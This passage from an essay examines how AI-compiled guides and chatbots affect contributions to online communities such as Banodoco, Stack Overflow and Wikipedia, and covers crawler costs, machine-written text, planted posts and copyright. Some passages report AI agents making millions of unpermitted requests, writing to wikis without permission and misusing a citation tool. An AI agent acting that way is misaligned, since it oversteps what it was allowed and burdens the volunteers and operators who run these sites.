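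The kind of content mattered too. Zhang and colleagues had a model classify each community by whether readers could get most of its value from the posts alone or needed the discussion. Communities built around discussion, advice and personal experience gained 17.6 comments a day, while the more factual ones gained 7.7. After Google introduced AI Mode, which lets people ask the search engine follow-up questions, the experience-based communities lost their advantage in comments, and their advantage in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. It seems that readers still wanted the discussion after reading a fixed summary, but that many were satisfied once they could have a conversation with the AI.

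### When a platform summarises its own users

The closest parallel to a compiled guide is a platform that puts AI summaries above its own users' posts or reviews. Online shops do this with product reviews, and Reddit does something similar with Reddit Answers. No published study appears to have tested whether people contribute less to pages with such summaries. A platform could test this fairly easily by showing summaries on a random half of its threads and counting the replies to each half over the next few months.

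Research on these summaries has looked at readers instead. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries of shoppers' reviews along with the reviews. The summaries shifted participants' attitudes, negative summaries more than positive ones. Participants underestimated this effect, and sometimes rated the summaries as less helpful than the reviews even though the summaries had influenced them more. Whatever they read first influenced them most, and only the reviews could displace an opinion they had already formed.

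A reader who starts with a guide may therefore form a view from it and keep that view unless the original posts are easy to reach. The experiment can't show whether that reader would later answer someone else's question. People who read less of a thread might reply to it less, but those who understand the subject better from a summary might have more to add.

### What carries over to a small community's guide

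A compiled guide should substitute for its source community less than a chatbot does, because it covers only what its compiler put in and can't take a follow-up question. Someone who finds that a fix doesn't work on an older graphics card still has to ask a person. AI Mode's effect on Reddit suggests that this limitation protects the community. Adding a question-answering tool to the guide, as the Banodoco project considered, makes it more like a chatbot, which has the worse record of drawing people away from the sources.

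The effect also depends on how much of a community's knowledge is available to chatbots. Han and colleagues found that programming languages with little earlier discussion lost questions more slowly, presumably because chatbots had less training data about them. Many small communities have had the same protection because their knowledge was in private chats that no model was trained on. Publishing a guide on the open web weakens this protection, since search engines can summarise the guide and later models can train on it. As a result, more people may turn to other companies' chatbots instead of the community than turn to the guide itself. Lyu and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles lost more views when a chatbot could produce similar text, and a published guide gives chatbots the material to produce similar text about the community's subject.

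Chat servers such as those on Discord have almost no search traffic to lose, because search engines normally can't index what members write there. A public guide that links back to a server might bring in people who had never heard of it. Open forums are at more risk, because they lose visitors when a guide ranks above them in search results and answers the question. Zhang and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging for little-known forums, but the summaries in that study cited the communities, and an outsider's guide might not.

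Most communities fall somewhere between Stack Overflow and Reddit. On Banodoco, a question about how much memory a video needs is like those people used to ask on Stack Overflow, and a guide could easily answer it. But members also post their own films and talk about each other's work, which a guide can't replace. A guide would therefore probably remove many routine questions and leave most of the conversation. Regulars might welcome this, depending on why they answer questions. But newcomers have often joined the conversation by asking a routine question, and those who find the answer in a guide may never speak to anyone.

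A small community would also struggle to measure the effect. Suppose members ask 40 questions a month, or 480 a year. If questions arrive independently, two years' totals will typically differ by about 31 through chance. A 5% fall, similar to Wikipedia's loss, would be only 24 questions, too few to distinguish from chance, while a 25% fall would be 120 and fairly clear. Questions actually come in bursts, such as when a software update breaks something, so the totals vary even more. The compiler would at least need to start counting well before publishing the guide, and to count both questions and the newcomers who return to post again.

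## Why do people contribute, and how does reuse change their reasons?

Hardly anyone earns money by answering strangers' questions on a forum, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Each answer adds to a public good, which everyone can use whether or not they helped make it. People have several reasons for contributing anyway, and a compiled guide affects some of these reasons much more than others.

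### Why people start and why they stay

Most people first post because they need help. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on question-and-answer sites and reports that only a minority of askers take part again after their first exchange. Those who stay have mixed motives. By answering questions, members can learn and show employers what they can do. Some enjoy helping. Others have received help and want to pass it on to someone else, which researchers call generalized reciprocity. People who come to see themselves as part of a group also tend to adopt its habits, which on a forum include helping.

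There is good experimental evidence that recognition motivates contributors. According to the same review, symbolic awards raised the retention of Wikipedia editors by about 20%. Tokens of thanks from other editors raised recipients' output by 60%, and the effect lasted more than 90 days. Paying contributors is riskier because it tends to crowd out the pleasure of helping.

Two more motives are wanting readers and believing in a shared resource. They are hard to tell apart because an author with more readers also does more for the resource, but people with different motives may react differently when someone else reuses their work. A Wikipedia editor who wants everyone to have access to human knowledge might be glad to see an article copied, while one who wants people to read and discuss the article on Wikipedia might not.

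The table shows how a guide would probably affect each reason. Most of it is inference, because nobody seems to have surveyed a community before and after a guide appeared.

| Reason to post | A guide weakens it when | A guide leaves it alone or strengthens it when |
|---|---|---|
| An audience | Readers stop at the guide | The guide names authors and they can see how many people read it |
| Recognition | Thanks go to the compiler, or to nobody | Each tip links to the member who worked it out |
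| Help in return | Members solve their routine problems without asking | A problem is too new or too odd for the guide |
| Learning | Easy questions disappear, and less experienced members lose their practice | Members learn by correcting its pages |
| Belonging | Newcomers have less reason to speak | Regulars come mainly for company |
| Belief in a shared resource | An outsider sells the result | The community owns it and anyone can read it |

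The last row depends on who compiles the material. A member who explained a fix so that anyone could use it may be happy to find it in the server's own guide but furious to find it on a page full of advertisements.

### The paradox of reuse

Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, described the paradox of reuse in a 2015 talk. According to *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017), the paradox is that Wikipedia and its sister sites power other companies' technologies, "which in turn reduce the need to visit Wikipedia". At the time, those technologies were Google's answer boxes and voice assistants such as Siri. People therefore have less reason to visit a community as its content becomes more useful elsewhere.

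McMahon, Johnson and Hecht studied how Google and Wikipedia depend on each other, using a browser extension that secretly removed Wikipedia's material from Google's results. Twenty-two people used it on their own computers for two to three weeks, and a larger group took part online. On searches where Wikipedia normally appeared, its presence raised the share of searches that led to a click by about 80%, so Google would lose a lot if Wikipedia declined. But Google's fact boxes, 60% of which contained material from Wikipedia, were reducing visits to Wikipedia.

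Fewer visits matter because new contributors start out as visitors. McMahon and colleagues describe, but did not test, a feared "death spiral" in which fewer visitors lead to fewer edits and fewer new editors, and then to worse content for everyone who reuses it. The blogger nmvg, in *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*, cites a rough 2011 estimate that 99.98% of Wikipedia's readers never edit. At that rate, Wikipedia would lose about two editors for every 10,000 readers it lost, if future editors are as easy to divert as other readers. They may be harder to divert, since someone who cares enough to correct an article may also care enough to click through to it.

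Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, separate two causes of the damage. An AI product can compete with a site for people's attention, and it can use the site's content without credit. They think attribution was a relatively simple fix for the paradox in the days of search engines. That seems too hopeful, because Google's AI summaries link to some of their sources and still appear to have reduced Wikipedia's visits from search by about 5%. A compiled guide can link every tip to its thread, but a reader whose problem is already solved has little reason to follow the link.

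### Chinese Wikipedia after the block

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked the Chinese-language Wikipedia in mainland China. Contributors elsewhere, such as in Taiwan and Hong Kong, could still read and edit it, but they had lost a large part of their audience. *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) compared what these contributors did before and after the block.

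When the group shrank, the unblocked contributors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Standard theory predicted that they would contribute more, because people in a smaller group are less able to leave the work to others. Those who cared most about the social side of Wikipedia cut back the most, which supports Zhang and Zhu's explanation that contributors get more out of contributing when the group is larger. Zhu, quoted in CBS News' *How Chinese Wikipedia Proved that Benefits, Not Size, Matter*, suggested that contributors enjoy dealing with one another and find their work more meaningful when more people will see it.

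The block makes a good natural experiment because the contributors outside China did nothing to cause it. But it removed writers as well as readers. An editor in Taipei lost mainland colleagues who would have extended her articles or argued with her about them, and the censorship itself may have demoralised some editors. A guide mostly draws away people who read and ask questions, while the experts can still talk to each other. The 42.8% figure therefore doesn't predict what a guide would do to a forum, and it is probably much too high for a forum where people come mainly for the other regulars.

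### One vote from a stranger

Wachs and colleagues tested a much smaller change. From 20 June to 19 October 2022, their program picked new Stack Overflow questions at random four times a day and gave some of them one or two anonymous upvotes. The final sample had 22,856 people with one question each, none of whom knew about the experiment. The added votes looked like any others.

| Within four weeks, the person had | No added vote | One or two added votes | Relative increase |
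|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% |

The second vote made no detectable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a slight one. After twelve weeks, the effect on asking questions had almost disappeared, but people who had received an added vote were still 6.4% more likely to have answered one.

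The vote itself may matter less than the answers it brings. An upvote moves a question up Stack Overflow's rankings, so more people see it. About 56% of questions without an added vote received a new answer within four weeks, and an added vote raised this by almost nine percentage points. Wachs and colleagues estimate that receiving an answer could explain up to about two-thirds of the vote's effect on answering others, but only a fifth of its effect on asking again. The vote had no detectable effect on people whose question already had an answer when the vote arrived. People seem to start helping others partly because someone has helped them.

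Dropout makes this result less secure. About a third of the planned sample was lost, mostly because people deleted their questions, and the group without added votes lost more than the group with two. Wachs and colleagues write that the effects hold under worst-case assumptions about the missing people. Their figures support this for people who received one vote. But when they pool everyone who received votes, the worst-case range for the effect on answering is from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 2.9, which includes no effect.

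Someone who reads a guide can't upvote the original post or thank its author unless the compiler provides a way to do so. Without one, the guide removes some of the small signals that may keep people contributing. But the experiment added votes for people who had asked questions, and taking votes away from experts might have a larger or smaller effect. In a separate experiment that Wachs and colleagues describe, Jiang (2025) studied people more like those a guide depends on. Jiang gave anonymous upvotes to answers by people who were already active answerers, and they went on to write 15% more answers.

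### The Unsplash experiment

A guide also changes how a contribution is used after its author posts it, and that can matter to contributors even if nobody stops visiting the community. The best evidence comes from Unsplash, a stock photo site with about six million images. In the summer of 2020, it released 25,000 of them as a dataset for AI, with commercial use allowed. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert et al., 2024) uses difference-in-differences to compare 8,298 photographers who had work in the dataset with 3,754 who were eligible but had none in it.

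| Outcome | Effect of having work in the set |
|---|---|
| Still on the platform | About 0.8 percentage points less likely |
| New uploads | About 40% fewer |
| Variety of new photos | About 5% lower |
| Novelty of new photos | About 30% lower |

The extra departures were fewer than 1% of photographers. Unless those few had uploaded an enormous share of the photos, nearly all of the 40% fall came from people who kept their accounts but used them less, so a community that tracked only its membership would have missed it.

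Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes Unsplash as one of the world's largest free stock photography sites, so its contributors had already agreed to let strangers use their pictures for free. The release didn't hide the originals or send viewers elsewhere, so the photographers' reaction can't have come from losing their audience and must have had to do with the new use itself.

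The comparison is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They might not have if prolific photographers were more likely to have at least one picture chosen, because people who have just been unusually active tend to slow down anyway. That slowdown would probably explain only part of a fall as large as 40%.

Most of the differences between people who answer questions and photographers suggest that answerers would react less strongly to reuse. A photographer may put free pictures online to attract paying clients, and a program trained on those pictures might compete for the same jobs. Peukert and colleagues found that professional and more successful photographers reacted more strongly than amateurs, which fits this explanation. Someone who explains how to stop an amplifier humming usually has no such income to protect. Answerers are also helping a particular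 person, who may thank them within minutes, while photographers usually upload pictures that nobody requested.

But some experts on forums resemble the professionals. Consultants answer questions to find customers, and programmers do it to win users for their own software, as Kijai may do on Banodoco. Losing these experts would also hurt a guide most. In 2020, few photographers had seen a program produce a convincing picture, whereas forum members today know what a chatbot can do with a good answer. For these reasons, the direction of the Unsplash result probably carries over to forums, at least for members who feel someone has taken their work, but the 40% figure may not.

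### A small model of audience and effort

A simple model shows how a loss of readers and a gain in credit could offset each other. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A person posts if

v × R ≥ c

where R is the number of readers, v is how much the person values each one, and c is what the post costs in time and trouble. Suppose v is 0.002 for everyone, and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 4. With 1,000 readers, v × R is 2, so the half of the members whose costs are 2 or less will post.

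| Situation | Readers, in forum equivalents | v × R | Share who post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 1,000 | 2.0 | 50% |
| A guide diverts 40% of readers | 600 | 1.2 | 30% |
| The guide also names authors to 3,000 readers, each worth a quarter as much | 600 + 750 = 1,350 | 2.7 | 67.5% |

Credit can therefore turn a loss into a gain, but only if authors value it enough. If a guide reader is worth a quarter as much to an author as a forum reader, the guide needs 1,600 readers to replace the 400 lost. With 3,000 guide readers, the community breaks even if each is worth about 13% as much as a forum reader. If authors never learn that anyone read their tips, the value is presumably close to zero. Banodoco's February guides printed usernames, but authors can't tell from that how many people saw their names.

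The model's biggest omission is that it ignores every motive except audience. Suppose half of the original benefit comes from company, learning and other things the guide doesn't affect. The rule becomes 0.001 × R + 1 ≥ c. Half the members still post when there are 1,000 readers, but when the guide diverts 40% of those readers, the share of members who post falls to 40% rather than 30%. The model also leaves out the quality of posts and differences between members, which matter when one person writes a tenth of the posts. It also assumes the guide doesn't change the effort of posting, c, although a guide could reduce it by answering the dull questions, or increase it if members felt they had to check its pages.

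Researchers have measured only one of these quantities, and in a different setting. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated a 5% loss for Wikipedia, far less than the 40% here. A 5% loss leaves 950 readers, and in the first version of the model 47.5% of members then post, a fall that a small community could hardly detect. Nobody has measured v, the spread of costs, or the value that authors place on a reader who sees their name in a guide. The Chinese Wikipedia study shows that people respond to the size of their group, and the upvote experiment shows that they respond to small signs of attention, but neither gives a value per reader.

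### How the loss reaches the guide

The table above also leaves out the effect of posting on readership. People visit a forum partly because there is something new to read. Suppose the number of readers is proportional to the share of members who post, and the guide still diverts 40% of readers. The two versions of the model then behave very differently.

| Round | Members care only about audience | Half the benefit comes from other reasons |
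|---|---|---|
| Before the guide | 50% post | 50% post |
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 2 | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 11% | 36% |
| Eventually | 0% | 36% |

In the first column, every fall in posting drives away more readers until the community dies, which is the death spiral that McMahon and colleagues describe. In the second, people's other reasons for posting stop the decline at about 36%. The model overstates the decline, since people also visit for old posts, but it shows why a community where people also socialize should survive a guide better than a site where they only exchange answers.

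A guide declines with its source because its new knowledge comes from new posts. If a forum has had steady posting for five years and posting then halves, a year later only 9% of its archive will be less than a year old, compared with 17% if posting had continued as before. This may not matter for a guide to garden birds, but it would matter a great deal for Banodoco, because Alibaba published WanAnimate in September 2025 and nothing in the archive before that month could explain how to use it. The older tips would still look sound even as the guide gradually fell behind the current software.

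*When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models a similar loop for the web as a whole. Traffic pays for new material, AI search diverts the traffic, and the volume, quality and lifetime of the material decline over time. In that model, publishers of good material also have alternatives, so they leave the common pool. A hobby forum doesn't depend on traffic revenue, so the financial half of the argument mostly doesn't apply. But its experts can still leave the common pool by moving their conversations to a private channel that compilers can't read.

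Chatbots keep getting better even though people have nearly stopped posting on Stack Overflow, which seems to contradict the idea that fewer public posts hurt the systems that reuse them. Vincent and Pham argue that people still put in the effort, but elsewhere. A programmer who fixes a bug with an AI coding tool still produces knowledge, but the record may end up on the AI company's servers, where it can help train the next model. Vincent and Pham think people may even be putting more effort into such work than before, and that the public benefits as long as companies sell access cheaply.

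That explanation is plausible for large AI companies, but it is little comfort to anyone compiling a guide, because a volunteer on Discord has no access to those private records. If members take their problems to a chatbot, its maker may learn from the solutions, but none of them will reach the guide. The guide could then go out of date even as the models that write it improve.

### Do guides free experts for harder questions?

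Many experts would not count every lost question as a loss. Someone who has explained the same memory error forty times may be delighted to send the next person a link. This was the idea behind Ackerman and Malone's Answer Garden in 1990, and it is still the best argument that a guide can help the people who wrote its contents. A guide that replaced even one in twenty of Kijai's messages on Banodoco would have saved the time spent on more than 5,000 messages, which could have gone to harder problems or to the software people are asking about.

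There is some evidence that contributions improve when there are fewer of them. Peukert and colleagues cite a study by Quinn and Gutt (2025) that found fewer but better contributions on Stack Overflow. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the site's habitual answerers after ChatGPT's release. Experts may have used the time they saved to write better answers. But average quality would also have risen if easy questions and careless answers had moved elsewhere.

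Contributors may spend the freed time outside the community. On Stack Overflow, even advanced questions became much rarer, so the experts who stayed had fewer hard problems to work on. A guide is less likely than a chatbot to reduce the number of hard questions, but it could still give experts less reason to visit every day, so they might miss the hard questions that are posted.

Easy questions also give non-experts a chance to contribute. A member with a year's experience may have nothing to offer on hard questions but can answer easy ones, learn something and get thanked. Easy questions also bring in beginners, some of whom become helpers. In Wachs and colleagues' data, about 7.5% of first-time posters whose questions received no added vote answered someone else's question within four weeks. At that rate, if a guide kept 100 newcomers from asking, the community would lose seven or eight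 new helpers, though some of those newcomers would turn up later with a better question. Stack Overflow in 2022 was a very large site with a points system, so the rate on a small server could be quite different.

Whether a guide does more good than harm probably depends on which problem a community has. A server where three exhausted experts keep answering the same questions has more to gain from one than a quiet forum where a beginner's question starts most of the week's discussion. If an expert posts less after the guide is published, it could be because they have fewer repeat questions to answer or because they are losing interest in contributing. The compiler can't tell which from the number of messages, and would have to check whether hard questions are still getting answers and whether anyone new is giving them.

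## What other burdens fall on the source communities?

Reuse can also cost a community money and take up its members' time, even if they don't object to it. The community has to pay for the servers that automated programs read from and remove the machine-written text posted to its site.

### Crawlers and the server bill

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages one after another, costs a site more than a person who opens the same number of pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, keeps copies of recently requested pages in data centres around the world, so most readers get a page from a centre nearby. A crawler also requests articles that nobody has opened for months, and those requests are more expensive to serve because they have to travel to a main data centre. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that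 bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of this expensive traffic. By those figures, a bot's page view causes about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's.

The three authors, who work for the Foundation, also found that the bandwidth used to download images and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. This leaves less capacity for sudden surges in traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, some of the Foundation's connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

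The Wikipedia editor HaeB replied that the Foundation was partly to blame. It had offered no bulk download of its image library for more than a decade, so even a considerate developer who wanted the whole collection had to request the files one by one. Mueller answered that scrapers also take text that the Foundation does offer in bulk. A bulk download therefore helps with considerate developers but does little about other scrapers.

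*Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026), a white paper for the Swiss branch of the Wikimedia movement, gives more recent figures. The last figure in the table is the total for all bots minus identified crawlers.

| Automated page views per month | At their peak | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers that identify themselves | 5.9 billion (October 2023) | 3.5 billion |
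| Other automated programs | 4.5 billion (September 2025) | about 3.2 billion |

Both kinds of bot traffic were well below their peaks by March, though Tarkowski and Valdelli write that bot traffic "continues to grow". Bots still made up 35% of page views, partly because human views had fallen. In May 2026 people viewed 12.4 billion pages, the lowest monthly figure since the Foundation began collecting this data in 2015. Fewer human views make the bill harder to pay, since Wikipedia raises much of its money from banners shown to readers.

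Page views also leave out requests that programs make directly through Wikimedia's APIs. In *New global API rate limits*, Tweed (2026) announced limits on these requests in March because the load was still "unsustainable" and about a third of the requests came from programs that didn't identify themselves. He warned that the limits might slow a few of the volunteers' own tools.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation published an investigation of AI agents that it attributes to OpenAI. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the agents made millions of requests and may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries to Wikidata, Wikipedia's database of facts, timed out during that outage. The agents' role in the outage is uncertain, but the Foundation's staff had to spend time identifying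 them.

### Small forums

Few hobby forums have anyone to do that work. In April 2026 the forum of Build Your Own Arcade Controls, which holds 1.73 million posts, had 9,219 guests online and two logged-in members. PL1 (2026) reasoned in *Forum slow and timing out* that most were scrapers, because spammers were creating only about two accounts a day. Two months later the site's owner, saint (2026), wrote in *Bots ddosing the forum* that bots were taking down the web server. Doctor Seaweed Roll (2026) reported problems on the fan forum Kanzenshuu in *Anybody else getting server errors trying to access the forum?*, and the forum's co-owner said that AI scrapers almost always cause them.

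Very modest traffic can overwhelm a small site. In *What bizarre idiocy has lead to Anubus gatekeeping access to the Wiki?*, a volunteer who runs several small forums complains that AI bots knock them offline with tens of thousands of requests a day. Fifty thousand a day averages less than one a second, so either the requests come in bursts or the servers are very cheap.

AI crawlers may have contributed to the closure of one forum. Fournier-Viger (2025) reports in *Unusual Web traffic and end of the forum* that requests to his websites rose from about 3 million a month to 32 million in March 2025. All his sites kept failing, and in April he shut the forum, which few people were using by then. More than 90% of the requests came from Brazil, from many different addresses, and he suspected spammers trying to log in. In October 2025, the guest count on a small photography forum jumped from a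 few hundred to over 4,800, mostly from Brazil, Vietnam and Singapore. The administrators quoted in *BOT-WAR COMMAND CENTER "Crazy amount of guests"* (2026) blamed AI crawlers. Fournier-Viger's visitors may also have been crawlers, but a forum owner sees only addresses and requests and has to guess their purpose.

Compiling one guide adds little to this load if the compiler is careful. At 20 posts per request, a complete copy of Audio Science Review, the forum that the Kaiserslautern students summarised, takes roughly 100,000 to 150,000 requests, or a day or two at one per second. Fournier-Viger's server received 6 million requests in one day. The damage comes from many collectors each copying the same forum repeatedly. On-demand tools can put more load on a forum than compilers do, because they may fetch the same thread again for every question. A forum that compiles its own guide can read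 directly from its database, and on Discord the company pays for the servers.

### Machine-written text on Wikipedia

People also paste chatbot text into the communities that chatbots learned from. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated how much by counting words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They had a small OpenAI model revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and measured how the frequency of each word changed. For a single word, their estimate reduces to

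share influenced = (observed − expected) ÷ (expected × r)

where r is the relative change that the model makes. Suppose people would normally use a word 100 times in every million words and the model raises that by half, so that r is 0.5. If the word actually appears 100.5 times, the share is 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. Huang and colleagues combined many words in this way, subtracted the trend from before ChatGPT, and got about 1% for some subject categories in January 2025.

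That figure depends on which words are chosen, and people who have picked up a chatbot's phrasing would also raise it. It covers whole articles, including text written before chatbots existed, so the share in new text must be higher. The detector that Wiki Education used flagged about 6% of the new articles from its programmes. The Reddit study described earlier found an extra rise of two or three percentage points in informational communities, but it covered only ChatGPT's first six months.

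English Wikipedia's rules have become much stricter since then. In August 2025 it adopted a policy that lets editors nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. Since 20 March 2026, another policy has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article content.

Enforcing such rules takes volunteers' time, because a model can write an article in a minute but a reviewer has to open the sources. Wiki Education's staff got through about eight flagged articles per working day. Some cases also lead to arguments. Gizmodo reports that after Wikipedia's editors blocked an AI agent, its owner, Bryan Jacobs, called the ban an "overreaction" and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who was running it. Small wikis can face the same work with hardly anyone to do it. Fortune (2026) describes a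 largely dormant German programming wiki where AI agents made more than 15,000 edits, leaving its moderators to delete the pages.

### Newcomers with a model's draft

Chatbots may also make it harder for beginners to become useful members. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their edits. Experienced editors used the models to take on a wider range of work. They knew Wikipedia's requirements and could revise drafts to meet them, and other editors generally welcomed the results. New editors found it easier to start, but they relied on the model for knowledge they didn't have, and other editors often rejected their submissions.

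Newcomers to a community usually learn through small, low-risk tasks, such as fixing a typo or adding a reference. A beginner who submits a whole article from a chatbot skips those tasks and has to judge right away whether the text is neutral and whether the sources support it. Zhou and colleagues call this a paradox because contributing is now easier to start but harder to do well.

The explanation is sensible, but the evidence about beginners is thin. Only four of the 16 participants listed a few hundred edits or fewer. The study also did not include newcomers who wrote without a model, and Wikipedia rejected plenty of beginners' work before chatbots existed. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that automatic tools for catching vandals drove away well-meaning newcomers by undoing their edits. Rules against AI text could also drive away beginners whose own writing resembles a chatbot's.

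A compiled guide creates a similar problem even when the community wants it. Beginners lack the judgement to check its pages, so the work falls to the experts the guide was supposed to relieve. At ten seconds a line, reading Banodoco's 15,000 lines of new wiki once would take about 42 hours, not counting any time spent looking at the original messages.

### Why anyone would plant a post

Companies have long had a reason to disguise advertisements as ordinary recommendations on forums. AI systems give them more reason, because a post can now influence people who never open the thread. Google's summaries cite Reddit heavily, and Reddit Answers repeated a stranger's remark about heroin. A company selling heaters for 3D printers might post "I switched to this one and the jams stopped" under a few old questions in the hope that AI systems would repeat it, and a prankster could do the same for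 fun.

It is hard to estimate the number of planted promotional posts on Reddit from what moderators remove, because successful ones look like posts from satisfied customers and moderators mostly catch the clumsy ones. Honest members can also look suspicious. Kijai has answered many questions on Banodoco about software that Kijai wrote, and a strict rule against promoting one's own work could stop the server's most useful member from answering them.

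The Wikimedia Foundation fears that agents could make misleading edits at scale, but the edits in its October report were different. Greig writes that some never appeared on the site, and that in others agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from elsewhere. These edits show that AI agents will write to a public wiki without permission, but not that anyone was trying to change what a chatbot later tells its users.

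A small private server is a less attractive target for covert promotion, since a stranger has to join first and the regulars may notice if someone suddenly starts recommending one brand of heater. Publishing a guide on the open web makes the server more attractive, because any tip that gets into the guide reaches every reader under the community's name.

### How a compilation takes in bad posts

Planting a tip in a guide may be easy. Banodoco's first guide presented one member's remark as community consensus. Extraction selects specific tips, which a competent advertiser would write anyway. Emoji reactions are also easy to fake. Shipley considered running one group of messages through a more expensive model, and a message needed only three reactions to be included, so three extra accounts would be enough to get a planted message into the group.

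The later stages wouldn't necessarily catch a planted claim, which would pass a faithfulness check. If five accounts recommended the same heater, the merging stage would combine their posts into one tip with five sources, making a planted claim look better supported than a true one from a single member. With provenance, a reviewer might notice that all five accounts first posted in the same week, which the finished sentence alone wouldn't show.

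When a member pastes in a chatbot's answer without labelling it, the extraction step records it as the member's own knowledge. The guide may then present a model's guess as someone's experience with the hardware. Using only posts from before ChatGPT would avoid this, but Banodoco's archive begins in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

The guide's own mistakes could come back the same way. Suppose a newcomer read the false claim about WanAnimate in *Wan Video Ecosystem* and repeated it in the chat. At the next update, the chat would contain a real message, with an author and a date, that supported the error. The false claim would then pass the check against raw messages that Shipley adopted to prevent such mistakes.

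Nothing in the project's log indicates that this happened, or that anyone planted a post on Banodoco. The documented parts are that compilers give single remarks too much weight and that people post machine-written text. Huang and colleagues found in simulations that retrieval may work less well on Wikipedia text after a model has rewritten it. Later compilations could have the same problem, though an answer pasted into a chat log may behave differently from a rewritten encyclopedia article.

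### Retreat behind a login

A community that wants to keep crawlers out can restrict access to its site. In *Forum reduced availability*, Atarimaster lists the options for a forum about map-making software. The mildest is Anubis, a program that tests each visitor's browser before showing the page. Alternatively, the forum could let only registered users read it, or shut down temporarily. Atarimaster preferred Anubis, although a Safari user on another forum that used it sometimes had to submit a post two or three times. Anubis also blocks people who have turned off cookies or JavaScript.

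Some administrators fight back against crawlers. One, writing in *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, sends crawlers that ignore the site's instructions into an endless maze of nonsense pages, and counted about 6 million requests in two weeks. Each page of the maze links to more pages, so that figure doesn't measure the site's ordinary load.

Others have left the open web. A board member of a small charity for survivors of abuse writes in *AI and older websites* that the charity closed its public support forum because its volunteers could no longer keep up with screening out bots and malicious users. Fournier-Viger considered replacing his forum with a group on Reddit or WhatsApp. With a WhatsApp group, he wouldn't have had to run a server, but its members' answers wouldn't have appeared in web searches.

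Tarkowski and Valdelli name closing access as one of the two most common responses to AI among people who look after shared knowledge. They base this on conversations and organisations' strategies, not on a count of sites. The individual cases can't be used as a count either, because people had several reasons for leaving. Discord was drawing programmers away from forums around 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and the charity's troubles included human attackers. A researcher could measure how many forums are closing access by listing a few thousand open ones and checking every few months which still let visitors read without an account. Archived copies would extend the record back some years, and a short survey could ask owners who had closed their forums whether they did so because of crawlers or for other reasons.

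When a forum goes private, outsiders with the same problems as its members can no longer find the answers, and Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that Wikipedia's editors have fewer pages they can cite. Privacy is easily worth that loss for survivors of abuse, but it may not be for people who repair amplifiers. The forum also loses newcomers who would have found it through a search.

Making a community private only partly protects it from compilers. Anyone who can join a server can copy what they see, as Cai and colleagues did on TwitchDev, and the platform's owner has the messages either way. A closed community could publish its own guide while keeping its conversations private, which would give outsiders back some of the knowledge. But members would have to trust whoever decided what went into the guide.

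## Does a compiled guide infringe the copyright in the posts?

A compiler can usually use the fixes, settings and warnings from a forum without infringing anyone's copyright, because copyright protects how people write something, not the information itself. The risk comes from keeping too much of the members' wording. American and European law set slightly different limits on this, and several cases that could clarify them are still pending.

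### Who owns a post

The person who writes a post normally owns its copyright as soon as they type it, without registering it. Platforms' terms usually leave ownership with the member and give the company a non-exclusive licence to store, copy and display the text. Under American law, a company with only that licence can't sue for infringement when someone copies a post, because only the owner of an exclusive right can.

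A platform may already have permission to compile its users' posts, depending on its terms. Outsiders and the community itself don't have that permission. The administrator of a Discord server has no copyright in other members' messages, and if forty regulars wrote them, each regular owns the copyright in their own, even if they are all on friendly terms.

Members don't always own the copyright in what they post. An employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their jobs, which covers most messages in a company's Slack. A member who pastes in a page of a manual doesn't gain the copyright in it. A pasted chatbot answer may have no copyright owner in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

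Members are unlikely to sue even if a guide infringes their copyright, because few would gain much from it. Americans have to register a work with the US Copyright Office before they can sue over it. Those who register too late generally can't recover legal fees or claim the fixed damages the law otherwise provides, which normally start at $750 per work. They can still seek their actual losses and the copier's profits, but the loss on a free post about a noisy amplifier is close to nothing.

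### Why the fix itself is free

Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery" from copyright protection. Most of what belongs in a troubleshooting guide is a procedure or a discovery.

The leading case on facts is *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist wanted the listings for a directory of a larger area. When Rural refused to license them, Feist copied them, including four false entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that names and numbers are facts, that putting them in alphabetical order isn't creative, and that hard work alone doesn't earn a copyright.

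This is hard on communities. A Banodoco member may have spent a weekend dealing with crashes to learn how many frames a 3090 card can handle, but that work gives them no rights over the number.

*Feist* does allow copyright in a creative selection or arrangement of facts. If a member has chosen the twelve best add-ons and ranked them in a pinned post, copying that list is riskier than gathering the same twelve names from scattered chat.

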